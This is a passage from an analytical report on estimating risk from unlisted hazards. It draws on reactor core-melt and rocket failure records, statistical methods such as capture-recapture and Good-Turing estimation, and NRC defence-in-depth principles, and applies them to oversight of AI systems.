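By the end of 2012, the world's commercial reactors had run for 15,080 reactor-years. Benjamin and colleagues count three core-melt accidents in that time, or about one per 5,000 reactor-years, which is four times the rate predicted in a 1975 study. Two of the three, Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, happened within the first 4,000 reactor-years, a rate of one per 2,000, or ten times the prediction. They conclude that the total risk when the 1975 study appeared was 4 to 10 times the calculated risk.

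Other ways of counting change the answer:

| Count | Core melts | Reactor-years | Rate | Multiple of the prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All accidents, Fukushima once | 3 | 15,080 | 1 in 5,000 | 4 |
| Up to and including Chernobyl | 2 | 4,000 | 1 in 2,000 | 10 |
| After Chernobyl | 1 | 11,080 | 1 in 11,000 | 1.8 |
| Fukushima as three reactors | 5 | 15,080 | 1 in 3,000 | 6.6 |
| United States only | 1 | about 3,800 | 1 in 3,800 | 5 |

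If the 1975 figure had been exactly right for every reactor in the world, the expected number of accidents would have been 0.75, and the chance of three or more about 4 percent. That is fairly good evidence that the prediction was too low. However, Rasmussen's team never claimed the figure was exact. Lewis and colleagues noted that the study reported medians, and that some readers took them for averages, which are higher. If one in 20,000 was the median of a lognormal distribution, the skewed curve the team generally used, and the factor of five marked a 90 percent range, the chance of three or more accidents was about 15 percent. The record therefore counts against the study but does not refute it.

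The factor of four is also uncertain, because three accidents in 15,080 reactor-years are compatible with a true rate from 1.1 to 10 times the prediction, again using a 90 percent range. The factor of ten is weaker evidence because it comes from stopping the count just after the second accident. Even with a constant accident rate, there would be about a one-in-six chance of at least two of the three accidents falling in the first 4,000 reactor-years.

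The study covered two types of American water-cooled reactor, so Chernobyl, which had a different design, was outside its scope. The American record alone, with one core melt, is compatible with a rate from about a quarter of the predicted one to 25 times it. American plants also differed from one another. By 1984 published PRAs gave core-melt frequencies from about one in 100,000 to one in 1,000 per reactor-year. Rasmussen's team had examined only two reactors in detail and applied the results to 98 others. One of the two had an automatic pump shutdown that cut its calculated probability of one type of core melt tenfold, and many of the 98 lacked this feature.

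Whether to count Fukushima once depends on the question. A single wave caused all three melts, so anyone calculating the odds of independent accidents should count one. But the prediction was per reactor, and three reactors melted. (Benjamin and colleagues describe the damage as two reactors and a pool of spent fuel, which is not the usual account.)

Their conclusion about where the extra risk came from also depends on how each accident is classified. They count only Fukushima as a known risk, and one accident in about 15,000 reactor-years is close to the prediction. They attribute the other two accidents, two-thirds of the total, to unknown and underappreciated risks. If Three Mile Island is also counted as a known risk, as the NRC's reading would allow, that share falls to one-third. If Fukushima is then reclassified as unknown or underappreciated, the share returns to two-thirds, but with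 Fukushima in place of Three Mile Island.

Other analysts, all writing before Chernobyl, reached different conclusions from the early record. The *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, which compared the committee's findings with those of the power industry's research institute, argued that the 1975 results were most likely too pessimistic and, at worst, too optimistic by less than a factor of four. In 1982 Science Applications Inc. concluded that the study had underestimated the probabilities, while the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations thought the company's figures were 30 times too high. Two years later the Nuclear Regulatory Commission reported that early results from its accident precursor programme agreed with PRA estimates to within about a factor of ten.

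Rasmussen later observed that the 1975 estimate agreed closely with the NRC's study of five plants, published around 1990. This agreement gives the estimate only limited support, because two PRAs can agree while leaving out the same things.

### Failure rates of new rockets

Launchers fail far more often than reactors melt down, so they provide more data. Benjamin and colleagues collected the records of 19 launch systems that entered service between 1957 and 1998. On average, 28 percent of a system's first five launches failed, about four times the 7 percent failure rate for all launches up to 1999.

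They then examined three families of rocket more closely. Hardly any early launcher had a PRA, so there was no prediction to compare with the failures. Instead, they calculated the initial failure rate from the number of launches it took to reach ten failures. Atlas, for example, had ten in its first 19 flights, a rate of 53 percent. They set the known risk much lower, apparently by projecting the later, slowly improving part of the record back to the first flight. For the Soviet Molniya and Soyuz rockets, the fitted curve for all risks starts at 72 percent and the curve for known risks at 7.3 percent, a ratio of about 10.

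| System | Initial total risk divided by initial known risk | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|
| Molniya/Soyuz | about 10 | New technology, extreme time pressure early in the Cold War |
| Space Shuttle, before flight 25 | about 5 | New combination of technologies, significant time pressure |
| Atlas | about 3 | Early Cold War, moderately strong time pressure |
| Delta | about 1 | Developed from the Thor rocket, with its unreliable parts replaced |

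Thor had failed five times in its first ten launches, and those failures exposed many of the problems before Delta flew, so Delta's low ratio does not mean that its engineers foresaw everything. An assessor who looked only at Delta would miss those earlier failures. Benjamin and colleagues are cautious about the result. For a new system developed in similarly favourable conditions, they recommend an allowance for unknown and underappreciated risks equal to the known risk, which implies a ratio of two.

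The launcher ratios compare early failures with later ones. Calling the difference "unknown or underappreciated" assumes that engineers would have predicted the later rate at the start. Some engineers who worked on the first large rockets under time pressure may have expected many failures and accepted them. The paper acknowledges that the numbers also depend on the method, since other analysts of the same data obtained initial failure rates both well above and well below these.

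The ratios fell with experience. In the fitted curves, the total chance of loss halves in about 40 flights while unknown and underappreciated risks dominate it. Benjamin and colleagues attribute this to the common policy of changing the design or operating procedure to remove a cause once a failure had revealed it. Known risks fell more slowly and less evenly, halving in about 115 flights for the Shuttle and about 770 for Molniya and Soyuz. The Shuttle's known risks may have fallen faster because it always carried a crew.

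The 40-flight figure should be given limited weight. The curves for all four vehicles decline at exactly the same rate, 1.8 percent a flight, which would be unlikely if each curve had been fitted separately. The number of flights is also a poor measure of how much engineers learned. They could remove a cause of failure only after they had recognised it, often by losing a rocket, so a flight that revealed no causes didn't help them make the next one safer.

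### How much of the Shuttle ratio depends on hindsight

By the end of the Shuttle programme, NASA analysts had a full probabilistic risk assessment of the Shuttle. In 2011 Teri Hamlin and her colleagues used it to estimate the risk of earlier flights, changing the model to match the Shuttle's design at each stage. They put the risk of losing the crew on the first flight, in 1981, at one in 12.

To estimate what a good PRA would have shown at the time, Benjamin and colleagues changed two probabilities in Hamlin's model. For debris striking the Shuttle during ascent and for catastrophic booster failure, they used the much lower values that analysts assigned by the end of the programme. The resulting total was about a fifth of Hamlin's figure before flight 25, Challenger's last, and about a third before flight 87.

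The ratio of five therefore compares two versions of a later model. It assumes an analyst in 1985 would have given the boosters about the same chance of failure as analysts gave them after the redesign. Real estimates from the period varied far more. In 1982 the J. H. Wiggins Company used engineering judgment to estimate the risk at one in 1,000 to one in 10,000, 80 to 800 times lower than Hamlin's figure for the first flight. A year later R. K. Weatherwax, using more failure data, estimated one in 35, about a third of Hamlin's figure.

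Comparing later estimates depends less on reconstruction. Limited PRAs of the Shuttle put the risk at one in 131 in 1995 and one in 234 in 1998. After the loss of Columbia in 2003, full PRAs put it between one in 61 and one in 90. These figures do not isolate the effect of hindsight, because the later studies covered more of the Shuttle and NASA had changed the vehicle.

One such change made the Shuttle more dangerous. In the late 1990s, NASA stopped using Freon to apply foam to the external tank, to comply with a federal directive. More debris then struck the Shuttle, and the estimated risk of losing the crew rose by about 80 percent. Risk therefore did not automatically fall from one flight to the next, even in a programme that investigated its failures.

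Another limit of the backward-looking model is that it includes only scenarios somebody had listed by the time NASA built it. A hazard that nobody recognised during the programme is missing from both numbers in the ratio, so the Shuttle figure cannot measure the share of risk that came from unlisted hazards. The count of core melts is better in this respect because it includes melts whose causes nobody had foreseen.

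### Conditions that go with high ratios

Benjamin and colleagues combined these comparisons with earlier research on accidents to identify conditions in which the true risk is likely to exceed the calculated risk by a wide margin:

- complex connections between parts of the system, which let a fault in one part disrupt another;
- technology that is new, or an existing technology in a new use;
- designs scaled up or down beyond what the engineers understand;
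- managers who put cost or schedule level with safety, or above it;
- a rigid hierarchy that keeps information from reaching the people who need it;
- responsibility divided among suppliers without adequate oversight;
- pressure to meet optimistic schedules and budgets.

They single out the last condition. Their example of divided responsibility is the Mars Climate Orbiter, which NASA lost in 1999 because one organisation used metric units and another used imperial.

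The list is plausible, but four space programmes cannot show how much each condition matters. The Molniya and Soyuz designers used new technology under extreme time pressure, so their ratio of ten does not separate the two effects. The evidence on schedule pressure also comes largely from accident investigations, which leave out rushed projects that succeeded. Human reliability studies provide some independent support. One method that the paper cites multiplies the probability of human error by five when time is continually short.

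### Why a longer list would not have saved the Shuttles

Engineers knew about the hazards from the shuttle booster's O-rings and the tank's foam before either accident, but these hazards were underrated. Benjamin and colleagues think engineers had found most of the previously unknown hazards before the first launch, because much of the technology was mature and NASA had tested the new features extensively.

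In 1985, the list of Shuttle failure scenarios already included the booster joint, but at much too low a probability. Another week of brainstorming might have added scenarios without correcting that figure. The 24 safe flights before Challenger's last were weak evidence for it. Even if the risk of losing a crew had been one in 12 on each flight, the Shuttle would have had about a one in eight chance of completing all 24 safely.

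## Estimating the risk from unlisted AI hazards

Analysts could use the ratios from reactors and rockets to estimate how much of the risk from AI comes from unlisted hazards. They also have several other methods, which differ mainly in how much they require analysts to assume.

### A category for everything else

Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, define risk as a list of scenarios, each with a probability and a consequence. Critics of the Reactor Safety Study had objected that a finite list can't cover the infinite number of things that can go wrong, so nobody should trust the total. Kaplan and Garrick concede the point and add a single row covering all the scenarios nobody has thought of. This makes the list logically complete, and the two sides can then debate what probability to assign to that row.

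They reject the gap as a reason to stop building reactors, because an analysis of any alternative would have a gap too. That is true, but the gaps can differ greatly in size. A hospital considering an AI model to recommend doses can compare the model with its pharmacists, whose mistakes have a long record. The risk from unimagined scenarios is probably much larger for the model.

Kaplan and Garrick fill the row using Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in light of new evidence. Their evidence is that no scenario in the row has ever happened, since otherwise somebody would have moved it to its own row. This evidence is weak for AI. Suppose capable models have been in wide use for four years without a catastrophe from an unlisted hazard. Even if such catastrophes happened at an average rate of 0.75 a year, there would be about a 5 percent chance of four years without one. The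 clean record is therefore evidence only against very high rates, and the result depends almost entirely on what the analyst believed beforehand.

The count of zero is also less informative than it looks, because it would be zero no matter how often the list had failed. When a fire that nobody had modelled disables a plant's safety systems, analysts add such fires to the list, and the count for the last row goes back to zero. It would be more useful to record how many times an accident had forced analysts to add a row.

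Kaplan and Garrick asked for a curve in each row, rather than a single number, to show how strongly the analyst believes in each possible frequency. For unimagined scenarios, a curve that honestly reflects the analyst's uncertainty will be very wide. Their extra row did not settle the dispute. Many years later, Garrick still thought the incompleteness of the assessments stood out above all other criticisms of quantitative risk analysis.

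### Subtracting the known risk from the total

Everett and Dezfuli (2018), in *A Bayesian Solution to Incompleteness in Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, assume more and get a definite answer. Their analyst first estimates the total probability of failure, P_T, from experience with similar systems. A PRA supplies P_K, the probability of failure from known causes. If known and unknown causes strike independently, the probability of failure from unknown causes is

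P_U = (P_T − P_K)/(1 − P_K)

In their example the average values are 0.1 for P_K and 0.3 for P_T, so P_U is 0.2/0.9, or about 0.22. Put another way, 30 of every 100 rockets fail and known causes destroy 10 of them, so unknown causes must destroy 20 of the other 90. (Everett and Dezfuli also ran a simulation with a full range of values for each quantity, and got 0.23.)

The completeness factor, P_K/P_T, is the fraction of the total risk that the analysts identified, here about a third. An analyst can also use it to revise an earlier estimate of the total risk after seeing the PRA. Everett and Dezfuli assume a factor of about 0.3, which they consider roughly right for a new system developed under time pressure, such as the Space Shuttle. Dividing a PRA result of 0.1 by this factor gives an estimated total of about 0.33. Combining this with the earlier estimate of 0.3 gives 0.32.

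The revision can change the decision to accept or reject a risk. In Everett and Dezfuli's illustration, a manager who relied on the PRA alone would accept the system with great confidence, but in the revised estimate most of the probability lies in the unacceptable range.

The formula supplies no evidence about unknown causes. Any error in P_T produces a slightly larger error in P_U, about 11 percent larger when P_K is 0.1. Everett and Dezfuli's example of a good basis for P_T is the launch industry's record, in which failure rates have never fallen much below one in 200. That record, which a conventional PRA leaves out, gives an engineer reason to doubt that a new rocket will have a failure rate below one in 500, whatever its PRA shows.

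However, an analyst could easily count the same information twice. In the example, the beliefs about the total and about completeness have the same average, 0.3, and the same spread, and the combined estimate is more precise than either. If the analyst drew both beliefs from the Shuttle's history, the evidence does not justify that extra precision.

The method makes good use of safe flights as evidence. Each one lowers P_U, because it makes a common unknown fault less likely, but it hardly changes P_K, which analysts calculate from data on individual parts. To apply the method to AI, a developer would need a unit of operation comparable to a flight.

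### From a historical ratio to an unlisted share

The ratio K of total to known risk is the reciprocal of the completeness factor. If K is 5, the PRA covers one-fifth of the total risk and misses four-fifths. In general, it misses a fraction 1 − 1/K of the total risk.

That figure is a ceiling on the unlisted share, u, because the missing risk also includes underrated hazards. Benjamin and colleagues give guidelines for choosing a margin before a new system first operates, which convert as follows:

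| K | Conditions, in brief | Ceiling on u |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | At least 125 uses of the same or an equivalent system, and the risk has levelled off | 0 |
| About 2 | Little time pressure, familiar technology, safety ahead of cost and schedule | 0.5 |
| About 3 | Significant time pressure and new technology, but safety still comes first | 0.67 |
| About 5 | Significant time pressure and new technology, and safety does not come first | 0.8 |
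| Up to 10 | Extreme time pressure, and technology well beyond what the engineers understand | 0.9 |

Many observers would put a leading AI developer in one of the bottom two rows. But Benjamin and colleagues say the ratios apply only if the known risk comes from a full PRA, not from a limited study that deliberately leaves out important risks. No AI developer meets this condition. An assessment that covers four categories and ignores concentration of power is a limited study. Its true K could be higher than any in the table, partly because it omits hazards that appear in any academic catalogue.

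The true value of u could also be far below the ceiling. Before Challenger's last flight, the Shuttle's ratio was about five, which allows an unlisted share of up to 0.8. But the excess risk came from listed hazards that had been underrated, so it isn't evidence that the unlisted share was above zero. Even a small unlisted share can matter. With K at five, u reaches 0.02 if unlisted hazards make up just one-fortieth of the missing risk. At about that value, in the earlier example of three overseers, halving the unlisted share becomes as valuable as removing every common-cause failure among listed hazards.

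### What the overlap between two teams implies

Capture-recapture needs no history of similar systems. Ecologists developed it to count animals they cannot see. For example, they catch some fish, mark and release them, and later catch a second batch. If two-thirds of the second batch have marks, the first catch was probably about two-thirds of all the fish in the lake. *On the Versatility of Capture-Recapture Modeling* traces the calculation to Laplace, who used it in 1786 to estimate the population of France.

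Capture-recapture can be applied to hazards by treating the lists of two search teams as the two catches. Suppose one team finds 40 hazards, the other finds 30, and 20 are on both lists. The first team found two-thirds of the second team's hazards, so its 40 hazards should be about two-thirds of the total, which gives an estimate of 40 × 30/20 = 60. Together the teams found 50 different hazards, so an estimated 10 remain unfound.

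Other fields already use overlap in this way. Epidemiologists estimate the size of hidden populations from two or more incomplete lists, as Wesson (2022) explains in *Evaluating tools for capture recapture model selection*. The closest parallel to a hazard search is software inspection. In *Evaluating Capture-Recapture Models with Two Inspectors*, El Emam and Laitenberger (1999) examined estimates of how many defects two inspectors had missed. A manager can use such an estimate to decide whether to order another inspection.

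The estimate is very sensitive to the number of matches, as the same two lists show:

| Matches | Different hazards found | Estimated total | Estimated unfound | What might have caused it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 | 42 | 43 | 1 | Both teams remembered the same published list |
| 20 | 50 | 60 | 10 | The teams searched independently |
| 15 | 55 | 80 | 25 | The coordinator failed to recognise five matches |
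| 10 | 60 | 120 | 60 | The teams looked in different places |

The top row is the dangerous case for AI oversight. Two teams that copy from a shared list agree on nearly everything, so the calculation implies that almost nothing is left to find. The bottom row shows the opposite error. Kaplan, Haimes and Garrick (2001), in *Fitting Hierarchical Holographic Modeling into the Theory of Scenario Structuring*, point out that different search methods can produce different scenarios for the same problem. A coordinator who gives each team a different method, which is the best way to find hazards, will therefore tend to get a low overlap and an estimate that is too high.

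Deciding what counts as a match is hard too. Caseley, Guerra and Froom (2006) compared the hazard lists of two military contractors. One contractor listed stressful working conditions, inadequate training and inadequate technical manuals, where the other listed only "human error". That could be three matches, one or none. One contractor had also missed excessive vibration and the other inadequate ventilation, though both hazards seemed obvious afterwards. Medical lists have a simpler version of the matching problem, because a typing error in a patient's details can hide a match. Seber, Huakau and Simmons (2000), in *Capture–Recapture, Epidemiology, and List Mismatches*, correct for such errors by treating them like tags that fall off animals in wildlife studies.

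Even with perfect matching and complete independence, the estimate can be too low if some hazards are much harder to find than others. Suppose there are 100 hazards, and each team has a 90 percent chance of finding any one of 30 easy hazards and a 10 percent chance of finding any one of the 70 hard ones. On average, each team finds 34 hazards, 25 of which the other team also finds. The estimate is 34 × 34/25, or about 46. The teams have found 43 between them, so the coordinator would conclude that about three remain, when in fact 57 do, nearly all of them hard to find.

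Using more teams helps to some extent. *General Approaches to Capture-Recapture Sampling* describes statistical models that allow one catch to influence another, especially when there are several recaptures. With three teams, an analyst can estimate how much the teams in each pair influenced each other, but must still assume that no further influence affected all three together. The analyst cannot test that assumption with the data, because doing so would require a count of the hazards that nobody found. *A Comparison and Integration of Capture-Recapture Models* reports that, in software inspection, these methods are known to sometimes produce extreme underestimates or overestimates.

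The result is also a count of hazards, not a measure of risk. Ten unfound hazards out of 60 could account for almost none of the risk or nearly all of it. Low overlap between teams that used the same method still shows that the search is far from finished, but high overlap is much weaker evidence that it is complete.

### Estimating the chance of a new kind of event

Good-Turing estimation uses a single collection of events to estimate the probability that the next event will be of a kind not yet recorded. The estimate is the number of kinds recorded exactly once, divided by the total number of events. I. J. Good published the method in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing, his wartime colleague.

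Suppose an overseer has 200 reports of AI incidents, and 12 kinds of incident appear only once. The chance that the next report will describe a new kind is about 12/200, or 6 percent. One way to see this is to remove each report in turn and check whether its kind still appears among the other 199. It doesn't for the 12 reports that are the only ones of their kind, so 12 of the 200 removed reports would have described a new kind.

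This fixes the weakness in Kaplan and Garrick's count of zero. A kind of event that has occurred only once was until recently in the row for unimagined scenarios (or at least for scenarios that had never happened). The number of such kinds shows how often events from that row still occur.

The 6 percent is a share of incidents, though, and most incidents are minor. A kind of accident that makes up one incident in 10,000 has only a 2 percent chance of appearing among 200 reports. If it kills thousands of people, it could account for most of the expected deaths. Collecting more reports of ordinary failures makes the estimate more precise but no more relevant to such accidents. An overseer with nearly 39,000 attempts, as in Anthropic's red-teaming data from 2022, could estimate quite accurately the chance that one more short conversation would reveal a new type of bad behaviour. That estimate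 has little bearing on disasters that develop over a year in thousands of hospitals.

Restricting the data to serious accidents creates a different difficulty, because there are so few that the estimate depends heavily on how the analyst categorises them. The three core-melt accidents at commercial reactors each followed a different path, so the estimated chance that the next will follow a new path is three out of three. If the analyst groups them more broadly, as accidents in which operators could not control the core, they become one kind that has occurred three times, and the estimate falls to zero. A new path is also not necessarily an unlisted hazard, since somebody had recognised important parts of all three accidents in advance.

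### Why experience is a weak guide to new AI systems

Each method relies on the past in some way, and each is less reliable for AI for a different reason. Estimating P_T requires a class of similar systems, and people disagree about which class to use. A leading model resembles earlier models, but it also has something in common with other software, with a new drug that millions of people take at once, and with a new employee with access to a company's computers. Each comparison would suggest a different rate of disaster.

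Expert opinion is no substitute for an agreed class. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026), a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, cites a study in which a group of sceptics put the chance that AI will cause an existential catastrophe at 0.001 and a group of concerned experts put it at 0.25. If the known risk were 0.0005, the completeness factor would be 0.5 on the sceptics' estimate and 0.002 on the concerned experts', so the unlisted share would be at most 0.5 or 0.998 respectively. Much of the concerned group's estimate presumably came from hazards already on the lists, such as loss of control, so even subtracting the known risk from it would be partly meaningless.

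Rocket engineers learned from failures in flight, and Benjamin and colleagues estimate that they needed about 40 flights to halve the early risk. An AI developer may replace a model within months. This may not matter for harms that can occur in one conversation, because a popular model has millions of conversations a day. But for the dose model that learns the wrong lesson from a drug shortage, the equivalent of one flight might be a year of shortages, corrections and retraining, and the supplier would have replaced the model many times before 40 of those years had passed.

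However, successive models from one developer may be at least as closely related as the Delta rocket, which drew on lessons from Thor, was to its predecessor. A fault that the developer corrected in one model is less likely in the next. The comparison holds best for familiar behaviour in familiar uses, and fails where a model can do something its predecessor could not, because the developer has no earlier failures to learn from.

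New capabilities also violate a basic condition of capture-recapture. *On the Versatility of Capture-Recapture Modeling* says the standard calculation applies to a closed population, meaning that no animals enter or leave between the two catches. If a developer gives a model control of a payment system after the first team has finished, the second team may find hazards that didn't exist during the first search. A coordinator can avoid this by having both teams examine the same version, but the estimate then applies only to that version and its current uses.

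### Whether the outcomes can be listed at all

A more basic objection is that unlisted hazards have no probability to estimate. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) compares AI with new medicines. Doctors who fear that a drug will damage the liver know what liver damage is, how to detect it and how serious it is. The only thing they don't know is how often it will happen. This is uncertainty in the economist Frank Knight's sense, where people can list the possible events but cannot give them probabilities. Carpenter and colleagues argue that frontier AI is harder still, because nobody can list all the relevant events. They think probability theory loses much of its meaning here, since it starts from a set of outcomes that someone can describe.

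Kaplan and Garrick's extra row is a partial answer. Nobody can describe the individual scenarios in it, but people can define the row as a whole precisely enough to bet on. For example, two people could bet on whether, by 2035, an AI system will kill more than 50 people in one incident by a route that is on none of today's risk lists. A judge could settle the bet by comparing the investigators' report with the lists. A claim that can be settled this way can have a probability, though people may have very little evidence for estimating it.

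The objection is harder to answer for the size of the loss. Carpenter and colleagues point out that an analyst must know something about what could go wrong before estimating how much damage it would do. The bet sets a minimum of 50 deaths, but a decision-maker would want to know whether the likely figure was 60 or 60 million.

The paper proposes a process for imagining events that nobody has yet considered. One group writes a detailed story of a catastrophe, and a separate community of insurance underwriters estimates its probability and cost. An agency combines the results, publishes them, and commissions another story. The process is based on the US Terrorism Risk Insurance Program, which asked insurers to estimate their losses from an imaginary car bomb in Atlanta containing 15,000 curies of radioactive caesium, and specified the street corner, the hour and the wind. In the paper's similarly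 specific AI example, a terrorist uses an AI model to design a nerve agent and leaves traces of it in 20 New York subway cars.

Carpenter and colleagues want the writers and the underwriters to work independently. This helps because someone who has spent a month on a story is likely to find it convincing. They also expect the process to restrain pessimism, because an underwriter may give a frightening story a very low probability once every step is visible.

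The process improves the estimate of known risk but doesn't directly estimate the risk from hazards no one has imagined yet. An agency could get some indication of that risk from its own records of how much each story added to the total. If the first ten stories added a lot and the next ten added almost nothing, the remaining risk may be small, at least among the kinds of story these writers can invent. If the twentieth story added as much as the first, the agency should assume that the total still leaves out a lot of risk.

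### Reporting belief, plausibility and ignorance

Lohn proposes that analysts report their ignorance separately instead of folding it into one probability. He illustrates this with a six-sided die of which someone has seen only three faces, one with a star and two blank. That person might estimate the probability of rolling a star as one-third, the proportion among the faces they have seen. But the evidence guarantees only one star in six faces, so what Lohn calls Belief is 1/6. Two faces are known to be blank, so Plausibility, the share of faces that could still have a star, is 4/6. Ignorance is the difference between Plausibility and Belief, which is 3/6.

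For a catastrophe, the analyst gives three numbers that add up to one: the weight of evidence that it will happen, the weight of evidence that it will not, and ignorance. Lohn calculates the corresponding probability by dividing the first number by the sum of the first two. Very different states of knowledge can then produce the same probability:

| Evidence for | Evidence against | Ignorance | Probability | Plausibility |
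|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.996 | 0.25 | 0.997 |

The expert in the top row has studied the matter thoroughly and thinks catastrophe fairly unlikely, while the expert in the bottom row knows almost nothing. A minister who hears "25 percent" from both would mistakenly, though reasonably, treat them alike. Lohn also shows that the probabilities given by the sceptics and the concerned experts in the study could differ 250-fold even if both groups put the evidence for catastrophe at 0.0005 and disagreed only about how much evidence there was against it.

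The approach suits unlisted hazards because evidence for and against them causing a catastrophe is scarce. The evidence for such a catastrophe includes past cases in which an unrecognised hazard did great harm, such as chlorofluorocarbons damaging the ozone layer. Evidence against it might come from several search rounds by new teams that found nothing serious. An assessor could ask each expert Lohn's two extra questions, which are how strong the evidence is that the risk will occur and how strong the evidence is that it will not. The assessor could then report the remainder as ignorance.

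Combining the experts' answers is more awkward. If two independent experts are 15 and 20 percent certain of catastrophe and treat the rest as ignorance, Lohn's method gives a combined Belief of 0.32, because each has some evidence for catastrophe and neither has any against it. If they instead assign the remaining 85 and 80 percent to no catastrophe, the combined Belief is 0.042 by one standard rule and 0.03 by another. Lohn acknowledges that the choice of rule can produce strange results, that the experts are still trying to quantify the unknowable, and that they have had more practice with probabilities than with Beliefs.

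These numbers also do not determine what anyone should do. Suppose that Belief in a catastrophe is 0.01, Plausibility is 0.9, and a protection is worth buying if the probability of catastrophe is above 0.05. The evidence is compatible with both buying the protection and refusing it. The decision-maker still has to choose how cautious to be in the face of ignorance, but the gap between the two numbers at least makes that choice explicit.

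### Why leaving out the number does not avoid the problem

Given these difficulties, some assessors will prefer to give no estimate. The usual reply is that giving no estimate amounts to estimating zero. Benjamin and colleagues make a slightly milder claim, that anyone who sets a safety policy without a margin for unlisted risks is in effect assuming they are small compared with the known ones. They note that NASA and other agencies routinely required reserves for cost, schedule and weight, but not for the calculated probability of an accident.

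The reply is correct whenever someone compares the known risk with a limit. If a board will accept a total risk of one in 1,000 a year, and approves a system because its known risk is one in 1,200, it has assumed that the risks left out of the calculation add almost nothing. Mentioning unknown risks elsewhere in the report doesn't change that comparison.

The case for estimating the risk from unlisted hazards is weaker when nobody adds up the risks. A regulator who requires an emergency shutdown system for every large model has not assumed that unlisted hazards contribute nothing, and does not need to know whether they contribute a tenth of the risk or half. Publishing a poorly supported estimate can also mislead, because a developer who wants approval can base it on the most convenient class of similar systems, and readers may remember the result long after they have forgotten its basis.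 A range protects against this better than a single figure, provided that the assessor explains where both ends came from.

### How to report the estimate

A useful statement gives a range for u, the basis for each end, and the effect on the decision. Suppose an assessor adopts a range from 0 to 0.8. The upper end is based on the Shuttle's ratio of about five, and the lower end on the possibility that its excess risk could have come entirely from underrated hazards. The values in this range need not be equally likely. For each decision, the assessor then looks for the value of u at which the better choice changes. The two funding decisions below use the earlier example of three overseers with one list and assume that both options cost the same.

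| Decision | Where the better choice changes | What to tell the decision-maker |
|---|---|---|
| Hire a fourth overseer with the same list, or search for new hazards and halve u | u of about 0.0013 | The search is better across almost the whole range |
| Remove common-cause failures among listed hazards, or halve u | u just under 0.02 | The choice depends on whether u is very small |
| Release a system with a known risk of one in 10,000 a year, against a limit of one in 1,000 | K of 10 | The system stays within the limit at K of 5 |
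| Release a system with a known risk of one in 3,000 a year, against the same limit | K of 3 | The system could exceed the limit |

The release decisions use K instead of u because the limit applies to the total risk, and a death from an underrated hazard counts as much as one from an unlisted hazard. These decisions also depend on a credible figure for the known risk, which AI developers cannot yet supply for most hazards.

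If the better choice stays the same across the range, the decision-maker can act without waiting for a more precise estimate. If it changes, the assessor should name the evidence that would help most. For the system with a known risk of one in 3,000, that might be a full assessment of the omitted hazards, since including them in the known risk would remove one reason for a high K. Evidence to narrow the range for truly unlisted hazards may not exist until the system is in use.

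For the second funding decision, the finished entry might read: "The unlisted share is between 0 and 0.8. The upper end is based on the Space Shuttle, which may be a poor comparison. The lower end assumes that all the excess risk came from hazards people had recognised. Searching for new hazards is the better use of the money unless the share is below about 0.02, and we have no evidence that it is."

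## Protections that work without naming the hazard

Some protections limit the damage from hazards nobody has named, so an overseer can use them even if it cannot estimate how much of the risk comes from those hazards. Nuclear regulators relied on such protections before anyone calculated the risk of a reactor accident, and they still require them when the calculated risk is low.

### What the NRC requires besides a low calculated risk

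Drouin and colleagues accept that no analysis can deal with a failure mode nobody knows about. For these, they rely on some of the principles the NRC applies when a plant's owner asks to change the plant or the way it runs. The NRC's *An Approach for Using Probabilistic Risk Assessment in Risk-Informed Decisions* (2018) gives five:

1. The change meets current regulations, unless the owner is asking for an exemption.
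2. It is consistent with defence in depth.
3. It keeps sufficient safety margins.
4. Any increase in risk is small and fits the NRC's safety goals.
5. The owner monitors the effects.

Defence in depth, safety margins and monitoring are the three protections that cover unknown contributors to risk. A containment building holds in radioactive material whether a pipe broke or an operator made a mistake. If engineers expect a part to reach 900 degrees and choose one that survives 1,200, it will withstand any unforeseen effect that adds less than 300 degrees.

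Monitoring can reveal a decline that nobody predicted. For example, the NRC lets nuclear plant owners drop some special quality requirements for less important equipment, although experts have no agreed model of how much less reliable the equipment will become. The owner assumes that failures will increase by a certain factor, shows that the plant could tolerate that increase, and then checks that the actual increase stays below it. The owner doesn't have to predict why the equipment will fail, but Drouin and colleagues add that this works only if the owner can measure performance and will collect enough data to judge it.

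The NRC can therefore refuse a change even if the calculated risk is acceptable. Suppose an owner wants to stop maintaining the sprays that cool the containment building after an accident. Its PRA shows only one extra large release in 50 million years, mainly because core damage is so unlikely. But the plant would now depend more heavily on preventing core damage, and the calculation includes only the causes the owner listed. The NRC could reject the request on grounds of defence in depth alone.

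The NRC acknowledges that it could have let owners drop any measure that cost too much for the safety it added. It chose the stricter policy because of uncertainty, and because new safety issues keep emerging even in a mature industry.

The guidance is less helpful on how much protection is enough. Drouin and colleagues refer readers to their chapter on staff review for how to use safety margins against unknown contributors to risk, but that chapter gives no method for setting the size of a margin. It describes how NRC staff examine an application more closely as the calculated risk approaches the limit, and how they check the owner's monitoring plans even when the risk is a tenth of the limit.

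### The dispute over how much defence in depth is enough

In the late 1990s, as the NRC began to base more decisions on PRA, its Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards complained that "seemingly arbitrary appeals to defense in depth" had held up sensible changes (*The Role of Defense in Depth in a Risk-Informed Regulatory System*, 1999). For example, regulators were reluctant to set new limits on leaks from steam generator tubes because the tubes were one of the plant's barriers.

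J. N. Sorensen and three committee members described two positions in a paper attached to the committee's letter. People who hold one position, the "structuralists", decide which layers of protection are necessary by asking of each, "What if this barrier or safety feature fails?" They also want to balance preventing accidents, stopping them early and limiting the consequences. They therefore hold that a reactor must have a containment building and an emergency plan, however unlikely it is to need them. The NRC (1999) likewise counted caution, or asking "what if we are wrong", among the main strengths of its traditional rules.

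"Rationalists" use defence in depth to compensate for what analysts do not know. They set numerical limits on risk, carry out a PRA, examine its uncertainties and add protection until the uncertainty is acceptable. In the committee's example, a reactor suffers core damage once in 10,000 years and its containment fails in half of those accidents, which is generally enough to meet the NRC's goal for early deaths. If the estimate of large releases is more uncertain than policymakers allow, the designer must improve the containment or make such releases rarer. The committee acknowledged that, under a purely rationalist approach, a reactor could conceivably meet the limit on large releases without any containment.

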